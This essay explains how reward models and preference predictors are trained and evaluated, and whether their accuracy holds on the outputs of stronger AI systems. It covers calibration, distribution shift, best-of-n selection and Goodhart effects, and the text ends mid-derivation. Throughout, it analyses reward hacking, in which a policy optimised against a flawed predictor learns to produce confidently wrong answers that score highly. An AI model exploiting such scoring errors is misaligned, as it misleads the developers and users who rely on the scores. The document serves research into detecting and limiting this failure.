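# Whether models trained to predict human preferences stay accurate on the outputs of stronger AI systems

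## What preference predictors are and how they are tested

A preference predictor is a model trained on human comparisons of AI outputs to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Language model developers use these predictors because human judgement is slow and expensive, and because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of answers, a predictor learns from their choices, and the predictor then scores far more answers than people could read. A predictor used this way is called a reward model, and the model whose outputs it scores is called the policy.

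Preference predictors learn from comparisons of outputs from the models available at the time. Developers then apply them to the outputs of later, often better, models. Whether the predictors stay accurate is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how accuracy is defined and how the new outputs were produced.

### Collecting the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early and influential version of the process at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two candidate replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. Its instructions said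 that lying isn't helpful, but the team did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies that contained dead web links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

More recent practice is stricter. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explain their choice in a sentence or two. Questions in science and programming went to people with relevant degrees or work experience. For each pair, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. This left 40,476 comparisons with high agreement between annotators.

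Part of that agreement comes from the filter, which removes pairs that people disagree on from the training data and from any test set drawn from the same data. A predictor's test score therefore reflects the easier part of human judgement. The dataset's answers also came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a predictor trained on it has no training examples from later models.

### Fitting a scalar reward model

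A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. The layer takes the model's internal state at the end of an answer and outputs a numerical score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Annotators choose between answers instead of scoring them, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the two strengths alone. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ for two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

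$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of −4 and −5 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading raw scores as an absolute measure of value.

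Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}.$$

In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training is logistic regression on score differences. Each step widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer, and the size of the gradient with respect to that gap equals the probability the model had given to the other answer, which is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it.

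Because the formula gives each answer only one number, it cannot represent a circle of preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Where two groups of people want different things, it can only treat their disagreement as noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair for its intended purpose.

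### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge is a language model that does the same job by writing a verdict. A developer gives it instructions on how to judge, the user's question and two answers, and it usually writes a short explanation before the verdict. Most training methods need a number, and there are several ways to get one from the judge. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the common method, which is to take the log-probability that the judge assigns to the token naming answer A as the winner. Another method is to show the judge a single answer, ask whether it is good, and use the probability of "Yes". *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to write a percentage that should match the share of people who prefer one of the answers.

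Generative judges can give a written rationale for a human reader to check, while scalar models give only a score. It is less clear whether generative judges also handle unfamiliar outputs better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they generalise more robustly to datasets unlike their training data, but the RLHF textbook reports that they score below scalar models on the usual tests. The two kinds alternate near the top of the results table in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark for reward models, so the choice of format does not appear to decide how well a model performs.

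### Accuracy, calibration and the held-out test

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a predictor puts in the same order as the reference label. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it for a set $S$ of labelled pairs as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \Big( \mathbb{1}[r_c > r_r] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[r_c = r_r] \Big),$$

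where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts half, and guessing yields 50%.

Measured accuracy varies widely. *DualEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, includes a check of two reward models against human votes that had a clear winner. A proprietary reward model picked the winner in 88% of 120 mathematics pairs and 74% of 195 coding pairs. A public one picked it in 71% and 57%. With 195 pairs, sampling error alone is about 7 points either way, so 57% is barely distinguishable from a coin flip. If annotators agree with each other as loosely as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, a different voter would have preferred the reward model's choice in some of the 43% of pairs counted as wrong.

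Accuracy does not measure a predictor's confidence. Calibration measures how well that confidence matches how often the predictor is right. Among all pairs where a well-calibrated predictor gives one answer a 73% chance of being preferred, people choose that answer about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy against the gap between the two answers' scores and compared the result with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, while those also trained on harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident.

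The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is calculated by sorting pairs into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Confidence has to mean the probability of the answer that the predictor favours, whichever one people chose. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that if it means the probability of the answer people chose, every pair in the 70% bin counts as correct, since the chosen answer is by definition the right one, and a perfectly calibrated predictor looks 30 points off.

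Developers can also correct calibration after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on ordinary user conversations, used half of a benchmark to fit two parameters that convert score gaps into probabilities. The calibration error on the other half was under 3%. This is a good result for that benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the same parameters would work for pairs from other sources.

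Nearly all such figures come from a held-out test, in which the developer sets aside some examples before training and later tests the predictor on them. Bai and colleagues held out 5% of their data, or 35% when they needed better statistics on calibration. The held-out pairs are new to the predictor, but they come from the same crowdworkers, kinds of prompt and answer-writing models as the training pairs. The team vouched for the scores only on data like the training data and within the range of scores it had examined.

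Accuracy also fell within the held-out data when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored highly, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They offer three reasons: telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data held few excellent answers, and two excellent answers tend to have similar scores. A better policy produces more such pairs, so accuracy should fall somewhat even if nothing else about its outputs is unusual.

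### How new outputs reach a predictor

The simplest use of a preference predictor is best-of-n. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the predictor scores each, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the one with 0.7. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16. This selection leaves the policy unchanged, but it favors both good answers and answers that the predictor overrates.

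Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over and over. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its starting point, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from that start. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to home. Online preference optimisation reaches a similar end by another path: the current policy writes fresh pairs of answers, a predictor picks the winner of each pair, and the policy trains directly on those picks.

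In both methods, the predictor evaluates on-policy outputs, meaning answers from the model being trained (the policy). Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks consist of other models' answers, so benchmark accuracy may mislead if the policy's answers differ much from those.

Developers and evaluators also use predictors to compare newly released models. They give two models the same prompts, score both sets of answers and count wins. Score gaps convert directly into gaps in Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, at about 174 Elo points per unit of score. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's win rates with those implied by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. The reward model systematically overrated the answers of some models. A leaderboard built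 on its scores would have ranked those models too high, even if no single answer looked obviously misjudged.

How a predictor is used matters less than why the outputs it scores are new. Someone may have optimised a policy against this particular predictor, or built a more capable model without any reference to it. Optimisation steers the policy towards those of the predictor's errors that raise the score, because an undeserved high score is reinforced as much as a deserved one. An independently built model's answers may still be hard to rank, because they contain arguments or styles that were rare in the predictor's training data or because their flaws are subtle, but nothing has pushed the predictor's errors in one direction.

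Experiments tend to test a predictor either on a model trained against it or on independently trained models, seldom both, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an encouraging result for the first kind of test. Its judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on answers from four models, froze it, and trained a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, against it for 100 steps. As the fifth model's answers changed during training, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true rate of correct answers, so the model had not found a way to inflate its reward. But this model is far smaller than at least two of the four used for calibration, and 100 steps is a short run, so the experiment tests mild optimisation pressure and provides hardly any evidence about more capable models.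 *CHARM* provides an example of the second kind of test. It corrects a reward model using answers from two models, and the corrected scores also track human preferences better on models that were neither used in the correction nor trained against the reward model.

### The rating and the quality behind it

A preference predictor can be meant to predict either the rating people would give or the quality that the rating is supposed to track. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Even a careful label shows only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be false.

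A preference predictor can forecast raters' choices accurately and still score a wrong answer above a better one. Suppose a user asks for a proof that whenever $a^2$ divides $b^3$, $a$ divides $b$. The statement is false, since with $a = 8$ and $b = 4$, both $a^2$ and $b^3$ equal 64, but 8 does not divide 4. One model replies with a tidy argument that compares how often each prime appears in $a$ and in $b$. If the counts are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then $2\alpha \le 3\beta$, so $\alpha \le 1.5\beta$, and the argument concludes that $\alpha \le \beta$ because both are whole numbers. This last step fails when $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 2. Another model replies that it could not complete a proof and suspects a problem with the exponents. If eight out of ten hired raters, with a few minutes each, prefer the tidy argument, and the predictor scores it 1.39 higher, the forecast matches the raters,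 because that gap corresponds to 80%.

Errors of this kind do occur. When Bai and colleagues tested their largest model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was confidently wrong on three. In each, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading reply to an admission of ignorance. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), 16 of the 20 largest disagreements between an automated grader and human graders involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), models had to "prove" a false statement from abstract algebra. Human evaluators noticed that the statement was false and gave the submissions zero, but the language models acting as judges rewarded them.

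In those two studies of proofs, though, competent humans caught the mistake, so the judges were wrong about both the quality of the proof and the rating an expert would give. A prediction of what people would say needs to specify which people, how much time they have and what help they get. In the divisibility example, the same 80% forecast for the same proof would be bad if number theorists replaced the hurried raters. For some tasks, quality and people's ratings can hardly differ. There may be little to the quality of a short story, for example, beyond what attentive readers make of it.

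Test sets differ in the same way, though this often gets little notice. Malik and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by whether their labels record correctness or agreement with a human or AI judge. They chose correctness for most of their own benchmark, partly because preferences are subjective. If two predictors each have 80% pairwise accuracy, one against votes and the other against an answer key, the figures measure different abilities.

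## What held-out accuracy does and does not guarantee

If a developer draws 1,000 pairs at random from some source and the predictor orders 928 of them correctly, its accuracy on further pairs from that source is very probably within 2 points of 92.8%. The test doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on a different mix of pairs, which a stronger model is likely to produce. Because it measures an average, it is also weak evidence of accuracy on the few answers the predictor scores highest, which are the ones best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour.

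### When a stronger model changes the mix

Suppose answer pairs come in two types. In type A, the worse answer has an obvious fault, such as ignoring the question, and the predictor orders 95% of these pairs correctly. In type B, both answers are fluent and relevant, but one contains a subtle error. The predictor gets only 40% of these right, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because the flawed answer tends to sound more confident. If the held-out data are 96% type A and 4% type B, accuracy is

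$$0.96 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.40 = 0.928.$$

A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so more of its pairs turn on subtle ones. If the mix becomes 30% type A and 70% type B, accuracy is

$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.565.$$

The predictor is the same as before, and so is the correct label for every pair. Only the proportions have moved.

The developer would have had trouble foreseeing this. Among 1,000 held-out pairs, 960 are type A and produce 48 errors, while 40 are type B and produce 24. Someone reading through all 72 errors would mostly see slips on easy pairs. The overall accuracy gives no reason to sort the pairs by type, but a developer who already suspected subtle errors and did so would find that the model got only 16 of the 40 type B pairs right, which is clear evidence of a problem.

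A larger test helps if type B pairs are rare in the source. If the source contains none, even a million held-out pairs will only establish more precisely that accuracy on type A is 95%, and will provide no evidence about accuracy on type B. The absence of type B from a sample doesn't prove that the source has none, since a type that never appears in 1,000 random pairs could still make up about 0.3% of the source.

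### How far accuracy can fall

There is a general limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the correct label for each pair stays the same, then

$$|\mathrm{acc}_Q - \mathrm{acc}_P| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

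The proof is short. With the labels fixed, there is a fixed set of pairs that the predictor gets right. Its accuracy on the old pairs is the probability of that set under $P$, its accuracy on the new pairs is the probability of the same set under $Q$, and by definition no set's probability can change by more than the total variation distance. (Ties don't affect the result.)

In the example, the distance is 0.66 because the share of type B rises from 4% to 70%. The bound therefore allows accuracy to fall as low as 26.8%. Accuracy actually falls by 36.3 points, which is 0.66 times the 55-point gap between the predictor's accuracy on the two types.

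If people would also judge the same pair differently, the bound needs an extra term for how often the label changes. This term matters whenever the raters change. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version with separate terms for changed labels and changed inputs. Both terms are multiplied by 2 in this version because it compares a trained classifier with the best one in its class instead of following one fixed predictor.

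For language models, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Two models seldom write the same long answer word for word, so the total variation distance between their outputs may be close to 1 even when the predictor is equally accurate on both. It also can't be estimated accurately from samples without assumptions about the distributions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a less strict measure, the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-distance, which counts a difference between distributions only if it changes how often two predictors in a chosen class disagree. This helps when the class is simple, but predictors in a class as flexible as fine-tuned language models can probably disagree about almost anything, so I don't expect it to help much here.

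### Reweighting the old test

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, the old test can sometimes be reused. Statisticians call the situation covariate shift: the inputs have a new distribution, but the rule connecting inputs to labels is the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, and that weighting each test example by its importance removes the bias. The weight is the ratio of the example's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one,

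$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

In the example, each type A pair gets a weight of 0.30/0.96, or about 0.31, and each type B pair gets 0.70/0.04, or 17.5. The 912 correct type A pairs contribute 285, and the 16 correct type B pairs contribute 280. The total is 565 out of 1,000, or 56.5%, which matches the new accuracy and is calculated from the old test without any new labels.

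Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Almost half of the result now depends on 16 pairs, so the margin of error grows from under 2 points either way to about 13. The developer also needs a way to calculate the weights. One could use the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer, but small differences multiply over a long text. An answer of 200 tokens, each 5% more probable under the new model, gets a weight of about 17,000. Weighting by broad type avoids this, but the developer has to know that type B exists and be able to recognise it.

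Reweighting fails where the old data have no coverage. If type B never occurs in the old source, its weight has a zero in the denominator and there are no examples to apply it to. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* calls the requirement sufficient support, meaning that the old distribution must give at least some minimum probability to everything the new one can produce. Without it, determining the error rate on new data from old data requires further assumptions. Suppose the developer knows that 70% of the new pairs will be type B but has tested only type A, with 95% accuracy. The developer can then conclude only that accuracy on the new pairs will be between 28.5% and 98.5%.

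### Selection finds the rare errors

So far the predictor has scored whatever pairs it was given. Best-of-n adds a different problem, which arises even if the policy and prompts stay the same.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a wrongly top score, above every sound answer. A random pair contains such an answer about 0.2% of the time, so these errors lower pairwise accuracy by 0.2 points at most. A test of 1,000 pairs would include about two of them. But best-of-1,000 returns a bad answer whenever at least one turns up in the batch, and the probability of that is

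$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A predictor with nearly perfect accuracy thus picks a bad answer on about 63% of prompts, compared with 9.5% when n = 100 and 1.6% when n = 16. The harm from a rare error depends heavily on how hard the developer searches, and a held-out test involves no search.

Ordinary noise causes a milder form of the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, points out that an unbiased estimate becomes biased when one selects the option with the highest estimate. The selected option's estimate tends to be too high, because options are more likely to be selected when noise raises their estimates.

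### What a high score implies about quality

We can use a simple model to see how much of a high score is due to error by finding an answer's expected quality given its score. Let the score be $s = q + z$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $z$ is an error independent of $q$. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, respectively.

Choose a number $k$ so that $q - ks$ is uncorrelated with $s$. The covariance of $q$ and $s$ is $\sigma_q^2$ and the variance of $s$ is $\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2$, so $k$ must be the ratio of the two. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so learning $s$ reveals nothing about $q - ks$, whose average remains zero. Hence

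$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2}\, s.$$

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, expected quality is 0.8 times the score, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as their simplest account of optimisation against a flawed reward model. In this account, the score exaggerates the gain from optimising harder, but expected quality always rises with the score.

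Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connect the same model to pairwise accuracy. They calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a closed form. For two randomly drawn answers,

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_z}.$$

If a predictor's errors are normal and independent of what it is scoring, an accuracy of 75% means that half of a high score is luck, and an accuracy of 92.8% means that only about 5% of it is. The accuracy figure can't show whether those assumptions hold. In the A/B example, the predictor's errors are not normal and depend on the kind of answer it is scoring, so someone who knew only its headline accuracy and assumed independent normal errors would wrongly conclude that it was safe to optimise against.

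### Heavy tails and dependent errors

The comforting result depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1 and the developer keeps only answers that score above 10. A worthless answer needs an error above 10 to pass, while a perfect one needs an error above 9. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the perfect answer is nearly 15,000 times as likely to pass. If they instead follow a power law, with the chance of exceeding $x$ falling as $x^{-2.5}$, the perfect answer is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is less than 3% more likely to pass, so passing depends almost entirely on the error.

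*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several such cases. With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With exponential errors and bounded quality, expected quality plateaus as selection gets stronger. With power-law errors and bounded quality, expected quality first rises, then falls back to its level without selection. The correlation among the top-scoring options can also turn negative in this case, because a low-quality option needs a larger error to reach the top, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

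They also derive a rough rule that, when errors are thick-tailed, an overall correlation of 0.99 between score and quality is no longer a safe guide for selecting anything narrower than about the top 14%. Best-of-1,000 selection is far narrower than that, since it takes the top 0.1%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar pair of results. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of answers above a score threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If errors are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality also grows without limit. They also show that the KL term in the usual reinforcement learning objective does not protect against heavy tails. A policy can raise its average score arbitrarily high by giving a tiny probability to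 answers with enormous scores, while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for signs of heavy-tailed errors. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normally distributed, and an automated search for high-scoring token sequences did not find the extreme scores that would suggest heavy tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the tests measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

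Light-tailed errors are not enough if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. The predictor scores answers perfectly when their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre answers in between. The score is right on average at every level of quality. Yet selecting answers that score above 4 yields more than 500 mediocre ones for every one whose quality is actually above 4, and the ratio worsens as the threshold rises.

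I think this kind of dependence is the more realistic worry. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall at high scores, which independent normal noise cannot produce, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependent errors explain the fall. A reward model that overrates confident prose will make its largest errors on confident answers, a recognisable kind that a policy can learn to write.

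### From average error to loss after optimisation

These cases raise the question of whether any average error would be low enough. Theorists measure the harm from a flawed predictor as regret, the gap in true quality between what optimisation produced and what a better policy could have achieved. A 2024 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues concludes that a predictor with low training error can still lead to high regret (*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*).

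Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a related conclusion for methods that sample answers from a fixed policy and choose among them. They assume that the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's own answers is $\varepsilon^2$, a stronger assumption than good pairwise accuracy because it concerns the size of errors as well as the ranking. They then define the coverage coefficient of a better policy $\pi^*$ as

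$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one excellent answer that the existing policy writes once in 100 attempts, $C$ is 100. When $C$ is large, good answers are rare under the existing policy, so its outputs give little evidence about how the reward model scores good answers.

Their lower bound shows that any method of choosing has regret of at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ for some combination of true quality and reward model. It applies for values of $C$ from 16 up to the largest the policy allows. With $C = 100$ and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is at least 0.25. This worst-case bound doesn't measure how often such combinations occur, but it does show that a low average error alone cannot guarantee low regret.

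For best-of-n they also prove an upper bound on regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A larger n shrinks the first term, because a bigger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but it increases the second, because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. In the best-of-1,000 example, if the rare bad answers are worth 0 and score 1, and all other scores are exact, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001. The second term then reaches 1, the full range of the scale, at n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases results do get worse with n at that rate, so the growth is not just an artifact of a loose proof.

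Best-of-n comes close to the best achievable regret if the developer chooses n well and no answer is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the better policy than under the existing one. Huang and colleagues also propose a method that does so under the weaker, average form of coverage, by limiting how much more likely any answer can become, however many samples the developer draws. With a limit of 20 times, the one-in-1,000 bad answers could appear on at most 2% of prompts instead of 63%. However, choosing the ideal limit requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which nobody does in practice.

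### How well accuracy predicts results in experiments

Worst cases can understate how informative accuracy is in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each in turn served as the gold evaluator, a fixed stand-in for human judgement, while the team optimised policies against the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. These ten models differed mainly in label noise, and I expect a weaker relationship among reward models that make different systematic errors.

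Two of their findings bear on how to build a better test. Using test answers from the policy they were going to optimise did not consistently improve the prediction, and the quality of the answers mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, which makes sense because optimisation moves the policy towards top-ranked answers.

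Small differences in held-out performance may not predict which reward model will hold up under optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that, in a group of small reward models, the one with the worst validation loss held up while others with better losses did not. Razin and colleagues prove that even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

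### When generalisation is reasonable

A preference predictor may stay accurate on a stronger model's outputs, but its held-out accuracy alone is not enough reason to expect that.

Suppose the predictor's chance of being right depends only on a few properties of a pair of answers, such as their subject, their length and how far apart they are in quality. Other differences between old and new outputs would then not affect accuracy, and the developer could estimate accuracy on the new outputs by reweighting the held-out results by those properties alone. A stronger model's history essays may be better than its predecessor's and still be good or bad for familiar reasons. The argument is less convincing for a proof that uses a technique no earlier model could handle.

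The old data also have to cover those properties in the combinations that matter, including pairs where both answers are good. We can partly check this without labels by comparing old and new outputs on known properties. Checking whether the list of properties is complete requires some labels on the new outputs, but not many. If true accuracy had fallen to 56.5%, an estimate from 100 newly labelled pairs would typically be between about 47% and 66%, far below 92.8%.

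Finally, the optimisation has to be mild enough that it rarely selects errors too uncommon for the developer's test to rule out. If a test of 1,000 answers finds no badly overrated ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000. At that rate, best-of-4 would return a badly overrated answer on roughly 1% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on about 95%.

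## Accuracy on changed prompts, responses and datasets

Researchers can measure the effect of unfamiliar inputs by changing the text a trained predictor scores and testing it again. No policy is trained against the predictor in such a test, so optimisation cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The changes studied range from machine translation to datasets collected by other teams. Few involve answers from much stronger models, so the relevance of the other tests depends on how closely their changes resemble that case.

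### Changing prompts and answers separately

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an open reward model on human comparisons of summaries. The prompt was a post and each answer was a summary of it. The team machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original preference labels. Averaged over the three languages, the results were:

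| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by more than 6. One likely reason is that both summaries in a pair share the same post. If an unusual post shifts both scores together, the shift cancels out when the predictor compares them, whereas unusual summaries can shift the two scores by different amounts.

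Reward models may also seem robust to new prompts because they judge mainly how a summary reads. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This suggests that the model could often pick the preferred summary without a readable post. A model that judges mainly by how a summary reads would miss a fluent summary that misstates the post.

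In the second experiment, lightly scrambling the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Under heavy scrambling, confidence collapsed too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. Translated summaries produced results similar to those for summaries with about 15% of their words scrambled, which is in the overconfident range. This is worrying because a stronger model's answers will usually be fluent, on topic and in the same language, so they will closely resemble familiar text.

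Translation and scrambling are only loosely comparable to a switch to a stronger model, because they tend to damage answers rather than improve them. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that their word changes represent any real-world shift, and they note that the original labels may no longer be correct for heavily scrambled text. They also tested only one reward model on one dataset.

Judges also need not become overconfident on new answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a small policy against a judge and found that the judge's probabilities tracked the correctness of the policy's answers about twice as closely as those of a second judge calibrated on the same data. How a developer extracts a probability from a judge can therefore affect how well the judge's calibration carries over to new answers.

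### The case for generalising beyond the labels

Preference predictors may stay accurate on the outputs of stronger systems because of what language models learn before they are trained on preferences. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned a good deal about whether code does what the user asked. The human comparisons then only have to indicate which of the things it already represents should determine the score. If so, it may matter little that some labels are wrong or that the labelled answers came from weaker models. Developers could also build each new predictor from a stronger pretrained model, so that its ability to judge quality improves along with the outputs it has to judge.

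Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this argument at OpenAI and tested part of it. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

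$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 62% has recovered 10% of the gap, while a student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results were weakest for reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than the teacher.

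Methods that worked on other tasks did not close the gap in reward modelling. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in model size. Training a chain of intermediate models helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling. The best method for reward modelling was to first train the student on the task's text without labels, but this still left most of the gap.

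Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, as the hopeful view predicts. But in reward modelling with a large gap between teacher and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because the student first learned the task and then learned the teacher's mistakes.

A geometric argument shows when a student should beat its teacher. Let $f$ be the true answer, $w$ the teacher's prediction and $s$ the student's. Suppose that the functions the student can learn form a convex set containing $f$, and that training finds the member of this set closest to $w$. The angle at $s$ between the directions to $w$ and $f$ is then at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras

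$$\mathbb{E}(s-f)^2 \le \mathbb{E}(w-f)^2 - \mathbb{E}(w-s)^2.$$

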